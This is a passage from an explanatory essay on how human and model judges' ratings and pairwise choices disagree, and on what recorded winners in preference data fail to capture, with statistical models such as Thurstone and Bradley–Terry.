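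| | Selling prices, imaginary | Buying prices, imaginary | Selling prices, real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | 42.5% | 27.1% | 32.1% |
| Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher | 3.1% | 12.7% | 4.8% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether careless answers could explain this. Their model assumed that a person truly prefers the safe bet with probability *p*, and that choosing and pricing each have their own rate of random errors. To fit the three experiments, *p*(1 − *p*) would have to be 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, but its maximum is 0.25, when *p* is ½. With *p* at ½, random errors would produce both kinds of reversal equally often, whatever the error rates, but the table shows that one kind was far more common than the other.

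People weren't simply indifferent between the bets, either. In the first experiment, they rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, from 1 to 4. Their ratings for safe bets averaged 3.10 when they later reversed themselves and 3.06 when they didn't. Reversals can also be stable. In a transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic released, one student chose the safer of two bets all three times, yet he priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

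The researchers' main explanation is that pricing, unlike choosing, has an obvious starting point. A price is an amount of money, so people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for everything else, usually by too little. This hardly affects the safe bet, which needs little adjustment, but it leaves the long shot overpriced. The second experiment supports this. The larger the long shot's prize relative to the safe bet's, the more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55 across pairs), but the ratio had no relation to their choices (−0.03). Choices depended instead on which bet had the larger possible loss. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino. They describe the cause more generally as compatibility, meaning that people give more weight to information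 in the same form as their answer.

This may not apply to annotators. A score from 1 to 7 is not a price, and nothing in a poem translates directly into points. Tversky and colleagues note that in early work on gambles, ratings of attractiveness, like choices, depended mostly on the odds, while prices depended mostly on the payoffs. The results on gambles therefore show that the general assumption is false, but we can't use them to estimate how often it fails for scores and choices about texts.

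### How much did Bansal and colleagues' annotators disagree?

In 2023, Bansal and colleagues tested whether scores and choices agree on text. They took 500 pairs of answers by Alpaca-7B, a small model from that year, and had four people rate each answer from 1 to 7 and four people compare each pair. For the main analysis, they combined three people's judgments per item, used the ratings to determine a winner in each pair, and checked it against the choice people made. They repeated the test with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge on about 42,000 pairs.

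Their introduction reports that ratings and choices disagreed in 58% of cases for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Their tables have these two figures the other way round. The tables also show that most of the disagreement consists of ties:

| | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict from both tasks | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Ratings tied, choice named a winner | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Ratings named a winner, choice was "equal" | 17.5% | 19.4% |
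| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Outright reversals, where the scores favor one answer and the choice favors the other, make up about a quarter of the disagreements for people and 15% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. A tie in only one task is easy to explain even if each answer has a single underlying quality. For example, answers worth 5.1 and 5.4 both get a 5, but someone who sees them together may notice that one is better.

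The two tasks also produced ties in different ways. The comparison form told people to use the option "Equally Good/Bad" sparingly, and the rating form had no similar instruction. GPT-3.5-Turbo's prompt allowed it to choose only one answer or the other, with no option for a tie. The researchers recorded "equal" when its preference changed with the order of the answers, so the 47% of its comparisons that count as ties are cases where it contradicted itself within one task.

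Even when neither scoring nor choosing produced a tie, the two favored opposite answers in 34% of cases for people and 38% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Noise alone could produce this much conflict. If each task independently favors the better answer 78% of the time, the two conflict in 2 × 0.78 × 0.22, or 34%, of cases.

Different people did the two tasks, 13 for each, so some of the conflict is ordinary disagreement between people. (*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* wrongly describes them as the same annotators.) Bansal and colleagues also found that one person's choices matched the majority of three others' 62.7% of the time, counting a tie on one side as half a match. Scored the same way, people's ratings and choices matched 63.1% of the time. Switching tasks therefore lowered agreement little more than switching annotators did, though perhaps somewhat more, since the 63.1% figure combines three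 people on each side and should be less noisy.

The conflicting pairs were also closer in rating. When people's ratings and choices favored the same answer, the two answers' ratings differed by 1.58 points on average, compared with 1.28 when they favored different answers. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figures were 1.22 and 1.12. The drop is fairly small in both cases, so close ratings probably don't fully explain the conflicts.

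In a further test, annotators saw both answers together and rated each from 1 to 7. The winner differed from the one in the separate ratings 58% of the time, even though both tests used the same scale. This could mean that seeing the answers together changes how annotators rate them, or that ratings are unstable. Repeating the separate ratings would have helped show which.

### Dense answers and accurate ones

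According to the abstract's more specific explanation, people rate denser answers higher but prefer more accurate ones when they compare answers. The paper's own examples mostly suggest the opposite.

In one example, the instruction asks for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". One answer, a short question, breaks some of these rules, and the other, a rambling story about an orange, breaks nearly all of them. Raters gave the short question a 4 and the story a 2. But two of the three people who compared them preferred the story, one of them because it made "a riddle out of it" while the other answer was boring. In another example, raters gave a summary of a text about a video game a 5 and a passage copied from that text a 4. All three people who compared the two preferred the copied passage, mostly because it had more detail.

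A plausible explanation for the two examples is that broken rules stand out to a rater, who has only the instruction to check an answer against. Someone comparing two answers also notices which has more in it, as the work on evaluability would suggest. But this doesn't seem to describe the data as a whole. In people's comparisons, the chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and highly rated answers weren't noticeably longer than others. The explanations cover only 50 instructions, and the paper prints six of them.

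### Why the better model depended on the judge

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. People compared these picks with answers by DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the win rate of a random Alpaca answer.

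| How people judged the picks | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By rating | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Training on choices looks twice as good when people compare answers, but no better when they rate them. This may be because the reward model learns which features win comparisons, including any that matter less when an answer stands alone. Picking the best of 64 answers favours those features, and so do judges who compare. People showed this pattern even though GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied the training data, so if this explanation is right, people and GPT-3.5-Turbo must favour some of the same features when comparing answers.

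With 553 instructions, a win rate near 40% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 0.7-point difference in the last row could easily be due to chance, and the 5.9-point difference above it is only about twice its standard error if we treat the two win rates as independent. But similar reversals appeared with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge and a different kind of reward model. The model trained on ratings won by 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the answers, and lost by 43.9% to 47.3% when GPT-3.5-Turbo compared them. Converting the ratings into winners before training didn't remove the effect, so it seems to come from the judgments rather than the training formula.

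### Newer models

All of these models are now old. Bansal and colleagues also tried GPT-4, whose ratings and choices disagreed 50% of the time. Feng, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) with 13 models, several of them from 2025, using 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability, and in the hard set they all came from one model.

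| | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat: scores and choices agree | 78% | 42% |
| GPT-5-Chat: choice changes when the order is swapped | 14% | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro: scores and choices agree | 69% | 33% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro: choice changes when the order is swapped | 7% | 25% |

Models newer than GPT-3.5-Turbo therefore still have this problem, but its extent depends heavily on how far apart the answers are. In the hard set, the models often contradicted themselves even within one task. Two coin flips would agree half the time, so agreement of 42% or 33% presumably reflects many ties in one task or the other. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) likewise links model judges' inconsistency and their disagreement with people to the size of the gap. It adds that the pairs that cause most of the inconsistency often matter least for ranking.

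Noise in the choices can't explain all of the disagreement. On the easy set, Gemini-2.5-Pro changed its choice in only 7% of pairs when the order changed, yet its scores and choices disagreed in 31%. Coarse scores probably explain part of the rest. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), some model judges gave average scores between 7 and 8 even to answers that had lost a comparison. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reduced the conflict between scores and choices from 23.3% to 14.9% for Llama-3.1-70B by using a finer scale, averaging scores weighted by their probabilities, and using probabilities to settle unclear comparisons. More than a third of that model's conflict therefore came from how its judgments were recorded.

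Feng and colleagues also suspect that models change their criteria from pair to pair, which they call situational preference. When a model first wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair, its choices changed with the order of the answers 16% less often. This result is consistent with shifting criteria, but a rubric might also make a judge more careful in general.

### Irrelevant features that change a verdict

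Comparing two answers may draw attention to differences that shouldn't matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* with four judge models from the Llama and Qwen families. They took pairs of answers to questions in MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, and noted which answer each judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. The rewritten answer won in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the two answers, and in 9% when they scored each answer from 1 to 7.

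The difference in bias may be smaller than these figures suggest. On pairs that followed their instructions equally well, the scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, while the comparisons tied only 2% to 7% of the time. Tripathi and colleagues see this as a strength of scores, since the answers were equal on the criterion that mattered. But a scale that produces so many ties can also hide bias. If an assertive tone raises the judge's estimate of an answer from 5.1 to 5.4, the answer still gets a 5. And if the tone raises a losing answer's score only enough to tie, that doesn't count as a changed verdict.

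Another of their experiments partly answers this objection. They paired an answer that followed three formatting rules with an answer that broke one, two or three of them. Both methods usually identified the better answer. When the worse answer also sounded assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two rules, while scores stayed about as accurate. So the scale was fine enough to register broken rules, and scoring does seem to have kept these judges from being distracted by the assertive tone.

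Tripathi and colleagues tested no people, so we don't know whether scoring would protect human judges too. The lawyers in JudgmentBench were apparently swayed by length when they compared memos, but nobody measured whether length also affected their rubric scores. Two examples in Bansal and colleagues' paper fit the idea that comparing answers favours showy ones, but the paper's word counts do not. I expect the direction of the effect to carry over to people more readily than its size, because the size depends on how often a judge's scores tie. People's scores tie less often than those of the models Tripathi and colleagues tested, at least in Bansal and colleagues' data.

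### Noise, weights, or no single quality

The simplest explanation for such disagreement is noise in judging answers that are nearly tied. If so, conflicts should be concentrated among close pairs, and repeating either task should produce about as many disagreements as switching between scoring and choosing. Most of the evidence on texts fits this fairly well.

Another possible explanation is that annotators may weigh form and content differently when scoring than when comparing. Suppose an annotator gives form a weight of 0.7 when scoring and 0.4 when comparing, with the rest going to content. The clumsy sonnet rates 6 for form and 2 for content, and the free verse rates 2 and 6. The sonnet then scores higher, 4.8 to 3.2, but the free verse wins the comparison, 4.4 to 3.6. The same reversal would happen every time, so averaging more of this annotator's judgments wouldn't remove it.

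Lichtenstein and Slovic's data show how to tell these readings apart. In all three of their experiments, most reversals favoured the safe bet in the choice and the long shot in the price. In Bansal and colleagues' data, people's reversals split almost evenly, 7.8% one way and 6.4% the other, but this split is uninformative because "response 1" and "response 2" are arbitrary labels. One would have to label the answers by a feature, such as length or how closely they follow the instruction, and then see whether, for example, the longer answer wins more often in one task than in the other.

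The same people should also do each task twice. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students did both tasks, but the published comparison doesn't measure how often a student would have repeated a verdict. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, 15 experts both rated and compared 150 Chinese paintings. They agreed more on the order of the paintings when comparing them than when rating them (0.795 against 0.697, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the difference tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception. This could be because ratings are noisier, or because experts weigh a painting's features differently in the two tasks and agree more on the weights when comparing.

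There may also be no single quality to measure. This is hard to distinguish from different weights, since both predict stable, lopsided conflicts. The two explanations differ in whether anything makes one set of weights correct. When an answer breaks a formatting rule, the instruction provides that standard, and a judge who prefers the answer for its tone has made a mistake. For two poems, there may be no such standard. One could then show annotators their own conflicting verdicts and see whether they settle on one. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried this with 11 of their gamblers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after hearing how someone could use the inconsistency to keep taking their points, by selling them the long shot at their own high price, swapping it for the safe bet they preferred, and buying that back for less. The remaining two insisted that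 both answers reflected how they really felt.

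## What a recorded winner leaves out

Noise and shifting criteria can make a choice unreliable, but even a perfectly reliable choice leaves out the size of the gap.

### One bit per choice

A choice carries at most one bit, and less if the winner was predictable. If a developer expects the first answer to win with probability *p*, the record provides on average

*H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*

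bits. This is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5, 0.47 bits when it is 0.9 and 0.08 bits when it is 0.99. The most lopsided pairs therefore tend to provide the least information. Nobody needs an annotator to learn that a correct dose of a drug beats a fatal one. A developer might want to know how much the difference matters compared with other improvements, but the winner doesn't show that.

If annotators are consistent, comparing more pairs of the same answers can reveal only their order, and once a developer knows that order, further comparisons add no information. Three poems have six possible orders, so the winners of all three pairs together carry at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, because "A beats B" and "B beats C" imply "A beats C". Five answers make ten pairs but have 120 possible orders, so the ten winners carry at most 6.9 bits.

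### Same winners, different gaps

Stretching the quality scale without changing the order leaves every winner the same, so choices identify an order but not distances, as *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) notes. Here are the qualities that two invented annotators, Fay and Gus, assign to the three poems from the earlier example:

| | C, doggerel | B, clumsy sonnet | A, good sonnet | Gap from C to B | Gap from B to A |
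|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Gus | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Fay and Gus both prefer A, a good sonnet, to B, a clumsy one, and prefer either to C, which is doggerel. But Fay thinks the improvement from B to A is worth four times as much as the improvement from C to B, and Gus thinks the reverse.

This matters even for a single instruction if a model's answers vary. Suppose one model always writes the clumsy sonnet, while another writes the good sonnet half the time and doggerel the other half. The second model averages 3.5 for both annotators. Fay prefers the second model because she values the clumsy sonnet at only 2, but Gus values it at 5 and prefers the first. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example of a system that must choose between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic.

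The one-bit limit isn't what hides the sizes here. An annotator could also choose between getting the clumsy sonnet for certain and tossing a coin for one of the other two. The answer is still one bit, but it shows which gap is larger. By changing the odds, a developer can find the probability *p* of getting the good sonnet at which the annotator no longer cares which option they get:

*p = (quality of B − quality of C) / (quality of A − quality of C)*

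This is 0.2 for Fay and 0.8 for Gus. If each choice halves the range in which *p* can lie, seven choices narrow it to less than one percentage point. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses a classical result of this kind, that choices between lotteries determine values apart from an arbitrary unit and zero point. The result assumes that people judge a lottery by its average value, but research on gambling suggests that they don't always do so.

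### When order is enough

Skalse and colleagues also give a test for whether missing information matters. The missing information is harmless if every set of values that fits the data leads to the same decision. Picking the better of two answers passes this test, and so does picking the best of 64, because stretching the values without changing their order doesn't change which answer is best.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that a family of training goals all have the same solution, which is to give only the best answers. Each goal applies an increasing function to the probability that a model's answer wins, then averages the result over instructions and answers. The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the language model is free to give the best answer to every instruction, without giving up quality on one to gain it on another.

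The sizes of the gaps also don't matter if a new model's answers are at least as good as the old model's on every instruction and better on some, because its total gain is then always positive.

But developers usually penalise a model for moving away from its starting point, so that it keeps what it learned earlier. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, work with the standard form of this penalty, under which the ideal trained model gives an answer *y* a probability proportional to

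*π₀(y) × exp(u(y)/γ)*

where *π₀(y)* is the starting model's probability, *u(y)* is the score and *γ* is the strength of the penalty. The score is in the exponent, so the sizes of the gaps now matter even for one instruction with a best answer available. With *γ* = 1 and a starting model that writes each poem equally often, Fay's and Gus's qualities lead to different models:

| | C, doggerel | B, clumsy sonnet | A, good sonnet |
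|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Trained on Fay's qualities | 0.7% | 1.8% | 97.6% |
| Trained on Gus's qualities | 0.5% | 26.8% | 72.7% |

Wang and colleagues give an example with two answers that beat a reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. With ordinary Bradley–Terry scores and *γ* = 1, training multiplies the better answer's probability relative to the other by about ten. They argue that a person would see little difference between two such good answers, and propose a transformed score that keeps the order but reduces the factor to 1.01. In their experiments, the transformed scores produced better models. However, the winners alone would fit either score, and Wang and colleagues derived the transformation from their goal of producing answers good enough to beat the reference.

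*InfAlign* (2024) instead uses a score that depends only on how an answer ranks among the starting model's answers to the same instruction. Any rescaling that keeps the answers in the same order leaves this score unchanged, so a developer can compute it without knowing the sizes of the gaps between answers. But the method then sets those sizes by convention, so moving from the 50th to the 90th percentile counts the same for a question about medication as for a poem about roses.

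### A medical error against two points of style

Whitfill and Slocum give an example with two models and three instructions. One model, called the careful model here, fixes a dangerous medical error on one instruction. The other, the polished model, has slightly better spelling and style on the remaining two.

| Instruction | Winner | Size of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Medical question | careful model | 100 |
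| Another question | polished model | 0.2 |
| Another question | polished model | 0.2 |
| Total | | careful model leads by 99.6 |

If a developer records only winners, the polished model leads two to one. Counting wins would give the right result only if the medical improvement were worth less than 0.4.

Stretching the win rate can't correct this. Zhang and Ranganath prove that if an evaluation has to follow people's choices and weight instructions and answers by how often they occur, it must average the win probabilities, possibly after stretching each one. Suppose all three choices are certain, so each probability is 0 or 1, and let *h* be the stretching function. The careful model then gets [*h*(1) + 2*h*(0)] / 3 and the polished model gets [2*h*(1) + *h*(0)] / 3. The polished model is ahead for every increasing *h*. The score correctly measures how often people prefer a model's answer,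 but not how much good the model does.

Frequency still matters when we know the size of each improvement. An improvement of 100 equals 500 improvements of 0.2. If people asked more than 500 of the style questions for every medical one, the polished model would be better overall.

### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum turn the example into a general result, which has three premises:

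1. The developer has a preference over whole models, and it satisfies four standard conditions from decision theory: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Together, these mean that a model's value is the sum, over all instructions, of the average value of its answers.
2. The data consist of any number of pairs of answers to the same instruction, each with a record of which answer the developer's preference ranks higher.
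3. A training procedure sees only these data and the set of feasible models, meaning the models that training could produce. It has to select the most preferred feasible model for every possible preference and every feasible set.

They prove that no such procedure exists. To see why, suppose that only two models are feasible. The careful model is better on a medical question, the polished model is better on a question about style, and they are otherwise identical. Two developers, Hana and Ivo, value the improvements differently:

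| | Careful model's lead on the medical question | Polished model's lead on the style question | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 100 | 0.2 | careful |
| Ivo | 0.1 | 0.2 | polished |

Ivo's values for answers to the medical question are Hana's divided by 1,000, and their other values are the same. Dividing all the values for one instruction by the same positive number doesn't change which answer to that instruction is better, so Hana and Ivo record the same winner for every pair, however many pairs they compare. Unless it chooses at random, a procedure given the same data and the same two models must select the same model for both of them. Since Hana needs the careful model and Ivo needs the polished one, that choice is wrong for one of them. Tossing a coin would select the right model for each of them half the time, so it can't guarantee the right choice either.

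Lotteries between answers to one instruction wouldn't help either, because dividing the values of those answers by 1,000 leaves the choices unchanged too. These lotteries can show how the gaps between answers to the medical question compare with each other, but not with the gaps on the style question. That comparison requires a common unit for the values across all instructions.

Values for answers to different instructions don't need a common zero to be used for comparing models. Whitfill and Slocum show that adding a constant to the values of all answers to one instruction never changes which model is better, since every model has to answer that instruction and gains the same amount. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that data comparing poems only with poems and code only with code can't show whether a poem is better than a program. A developer choosing between models doesn't need to know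 that, but does need to know whether an improvement to the poem is worth more than an improvement to the program.

The four conditions in the first premise don't weaken the result. If no procedure can serve every developer whose preferences are this orderly, none can serve everyone in a larger group that also includes developers with less orderly preferences.

### If choices are noisy in the right way

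The proof requires Hana and Ivo to make the same choices every time. If people make more mistakes when two answers are close, their error rates give some information about the size of the gaps. Under the Bradley–Terry model, Hana would pick the careful model's medical answer almost every time, while Ivo would pick it only 52.5% of the time, so their data would differ and the proof would fail.

Skalse and colleagues prove that choices with noise of this form reveal the sizes of differences between answers, while error-free choices reveal only the order of the answers. But the researchers stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. For the noise to provide a common unit, a gap of a given size must also cause the same error rate on every instruction.

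Whitfill and Slocum doubt that error rates measure importance at all. Almost everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so both improvements would win nearly 100% of the time even though the second matters much more. This objection is strong when the better answer is obvious, but it leaves open how well error rates work for closer pairs.

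*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) covers the case where a developer draws all the winning answers from one source and all the losing answers from another, independently for each instruction. The Bradley–Terry model then fits the data perfectly, but an answer's score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the winning source is to produce it than the losing source is. The score therefore shows how typical the answer is of the winning source, which may have little to do with how much its improvement over a losing answer matters.

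### If some preferences or models are ruled out

Ivo's preference looks absurd because we know one of the questions is medical. The procedure in the theorem can't use this knowledge, because it must succeed for every possible preference. A developer who is willing to rule out preferences like Ivo's can do better.

Suppose the developer knows that no gap is more than *k* times as large as any other. A model with *w* wins and *l* losses is then certain to be better overall if

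*w > k × l*

If *k* is less than 2, two wins outweigh one loss. In the medical example *k* is 500, so the polished model would need more than 500 wins to outweigh one loss. The developer can't calculate *k* from the recorded winners and has to get it from somewhere else, such as a safety policy that defines how serious different kinds of errors are.

Voting theory has similar results, with voters in place of instructions and candidates in place of models. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) reviews how much a voting rule can lose in the worst case when it uses only rankings. In one standard setting with *m* candidates, the worst-case loss factor for any rule without randomness grows at least in proportion to *m*². If voters' dissatisfaction with candidates behaves like distance, the best rule always picks a candidate whose total dissatisfaction is at most three times the lowest possible.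 Restricting the possible preferences can therefore greatly reduce the worst-case loss, even if it doesn't eliminate it.

Some restrictions, however, provide no information about sizes. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) examines whether the rankings of language models on different metrics fit one shared ordering, which would avoid a well-known impossibility theorem about combining rankings. That kind of restriction concerns only the order of the models, so it wouldn't distinguish Hana's preference from Ivo's.

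The theorem also requires success for every feasible set of models, including sets that force a trade-off. If some feasible model were at least as good as the rest on every instruction, winners would be enough to find it. To show that real training involves trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on recorded winners without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start. In DPO, a higher loss on an example means the model leans further towards the losing answer than the starting model did.

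This is evidence of trade-offs in how well the model fits the data, but not necessarily in the quality of its answers. Some of the recorded winners may have been mistakes, and the loss is an imperfect measure of how good a model's answers are. In an example by Zhang and Ranganath with three possible answers, a model with a DPO loss of 0.51 beats the starting model 54% of the time, while one with a worse loss of 0.78 beats it 67% of the time.

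### If people can compare whole models

The theorem allows only comparisons between answers to the same instruction. If Hana and Ivo could compare the two models, a single choice would distinguish Hana from Ivo. That choice would also give only one bit of information, but it would be about the trade-off itself. With enough such choices, including some between models that give the better medical answer only some of the time, a developer could in principle work out the relative sizes of all the gaps.

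Whitfill and Slocum estimate that a person might need weeks of reading to decide which of two chatbots they prefer. They tested models that differed on only three instructions, so that the people they hired could judge each answer and also say which model they preferred overall. Across 401 such cases, DPO with only the recorded winners favoured the person's preferred model in 83% of cases. A version that also used how much money people said the improvements were worth did so in 90%.

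The two versions selected different models in only 48 cases (12%), so leaving out the size of each gap usually didn't change the decision in these small comparisons. The experiment can't show how often the sizes would matter for models that differ on thousands of instructions, where a few serious errors could be hidden among many small improvements in style.

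## How much of the gap repeated comparisons can recover

Each record contains only a winner, but the share of wins over repeated comparisons gives some information about the size of the gap, because annotators sometimes pick the worse poem and do so more often when the two are close in quality. If a good sonnet beats a clumsy one 75 times out of 100 and beats doggerel 99 times out of 100, the doggerel is probably further below the good sonnet in quality than the clumsy one is. If annotators always chose the better poem, repeating the comparison would add nothing.

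In 1927, the psychologist Thurstone turned this idea into a method of measurement in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He wanted to measure things like the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings, for which no physical instrument exists. He supposed that a person's impression of a specimen varies from one occasion to the next, and he defined the scale so that these impressions follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The centre of the curve is the specimen's value. The curve's standard deviation, which Thurstone called the discriminal dispersion, is large for ambiguous specimens.

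### From win rates to distances

Let *S₁* and *S₂* be the values of two poems, and *σ₁* and *σ₂* their dispersions. A person picks whichever poem makes the better impression at that moment. The difference between the two impressions is also normally distributed, with mean *S₁ − S₂* and standard deviation √(*σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂*), where *r* is the correlation between the two fluctuations. The first poem wins when this difference is positive, which happens with probability

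*p = Φ( (S₁ − S₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) )*

Here *Φ(z)* is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. To get from the win rate back to the gap, one finds the *z* for which *Φ(z) = p* and multiplies:

*S₁ − S₂ = z √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)*

If every pair could have its own correlation, there would always be more unknowns than win rates. Thurstone therefore described five cases, most of which add simplifying assumptions. In the simplest, Case V, all specimens have the same dispersion and the fluctuations are independent. With that dispersion as the unit, the square root is √2, and the gap is 1.41*z*. If the good sonnet beats the clumsy one 76% of the time, *z* is 0.71 and the gap is 1.

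The Bradley–Terry model starts from a different assumption. Each answer has a positive strength *u*, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths:

*p = u₁ / (u₁ + u₂)*

The odds of winning, *p / (1 − p)*, are then *u₁ / u₂*. If we define quality as the logarithm of strength, the ratio becomes a difference:

*gap = ln u₁ − ln u₂ = ln( p / (1 − p) )*

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) show in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that Thurstone's approach also leads to this formula if the fluctuations have the same spread for every answer and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed, instead of a normal one. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) collects many other derivations, some from general principles and some from stylised games.

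The Bradley–Terry model makes the testable prediction that odds multiply. If A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, A should beat C by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Thurstone's Case V predicts 87%, so it would take a great deal of data to tell the two models apart here. They differ more when the gaps are large. If A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C just as often, C should beat A about once in 360 comparisons according to Bradley–Terry, but only once in 2,000 according to Thurstone.

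| Win rate | Odds | Bradley–Terry gap | Case V gap | Standard error of the Bradley–Terry gap, 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 | 2.33 | 0.46 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 3.29 | 1.0 |

The two models use different units, so we can compare only the ratios between gaps within each model. The gap at a 99% win rate is 4.2 times the gap at 75% in one model and 3.4 times in the other. So even if we knew the win rates exactly, the relative size of a large gap would depend on which noise distribution we assume.

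### Why large gaps are hard to measure

The standard errors in the table come from the approximation

*standard error ≈ 1 / √( n p (1 − p) )*

where *n* is the number of comparisons. Near 100%, a tiny change in the win rate means a large change in the gap. Going from 75 wins in 100 to 76 raises the estimate by 0.05, while going from 98 to 99 raises it by 0.70. To measure a gap at 99% as precisely as 100 comparisons measure one at 75%, a developer would need about 1,900.

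The approximation understates the uncertainty in the last row. If the true win rate is 99% and people make 100 comparisons, there is a 37% chance that the worse answer never wins. The observed odds are then 100 to 0, so the estimated gap is infinite. There is also a 37% chance that the better answer loses once, which gives an estimated gap of 4.60, and an 18% chance that it loses twice, which gives 3.89.

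Suppose an answer wins 20 comparisons out of 20. A larger gap always makes this result more likely, so there is no best finite estimate, but we can still find a lower bound. An answer with a true win rate of 86% has a 5% chance of winning all 20, so we can be 95% confident that the rate is at least 86% and the gap at least 1.8. With 100 wins out of 100, the bound rises only to 3.5.

Occasional slips cause the opposite problem. If annotators click on the wrong answer 1% of the time, no answer can have a true win rate above 99%. The estimated gap then levels off at about 4.6, even if one answer is brilliant and the other is gibberish.

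Thurstone saw that win rates of 99% and 55% are not equally reliable and advised weighting them differently. If both come from the same number of judgments, his formula gives the 55% result about nine times the weight of the 99% result.

An answer of intermediate quality can help measure a large gap. If A beats C 99% of the time, an answer halfway between them would lose to A, and beat C, about 91% of the time. With 50 comparisons for each of these two pairs, the standard error of the whole gap falls from 1.0 to 0.7, and the chance of an infinite estimate falls from 37% to below 2%. This works only if the two smaller gaps add up to the whole gap, as the model assumes.

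Errors accumulate along a long chain of comparisons, which again makes the gap between its ends hard to estimate. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah and colleagues prove that with *d* answers and *n* comparisons, the total squared error in the worst case grows like *d²/n* if people compare every pair equally often. If they compare only neighbours in a chain, it grows at least as fast as *d³/n*. Comparing every answer with one central answer is about as good as comparing all pairs. If no comparison links one group of answers to another, the data give no information about the gap between the groups.

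### Error bounds for scores and comparisons

A developer with money for a fixed number of judgments has to decide what to spend it on. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah and colleagues model a score as an answer's quality plus normal noise. In a comparison, the annotator sees the gap plus normal noise and reports only which answer is ahead, as in Thurstone's Case V. The researchers spread the scores evenly over the answers and the comparisons evenly over the pairs. With enough judgments, the average squared error per answer is

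*scores: dσ_c² / n*

*comparisons: between 0.0008κ × dσ_o² / n and (5/κ²) × dσ_o² / n*

These are the errors of the best possible method when the true qualities are as hard to estimate as they can be. The symbols mean:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *d* | number of answers |
| *n* | total number of judgments |
| *σ_c* | standard deviation of the noise in one score |
| *σ_o* | standard deviation of the noise in one comparison |
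| *B* | limit on quality, so that every answer lies between −*B* and *B* |
| *κ* | *Φ(2B/σ_o) × [1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)]* |

Each answer gets *n/d* scores, and averaging them divides the variance of the noise by *n/d*. With 5 answers, 100 scores and *σ_c* = 1, the squared error is 0.05, so a typical estimate is off by about 0.22.

For comparisons, *2B* is the largest possible gap, and *κ* is the better answer's chance of winning at that gap times its chance of losing. This is the smallest value that *p(1 − p)* in the standard error formula can take. *κ* is 0.13 when *2B* equals *σ_o*, 0.022 when *2B* is twice *σ_o*, and 0.0013 when *2B* is three times *σ_o*, so the guarantee for comparisons quickly becomes very weak. If qualities have no limit, no method can guarantee a finite error, for the same reason that 20 wins out of 20 give no finite estimate of the gap.

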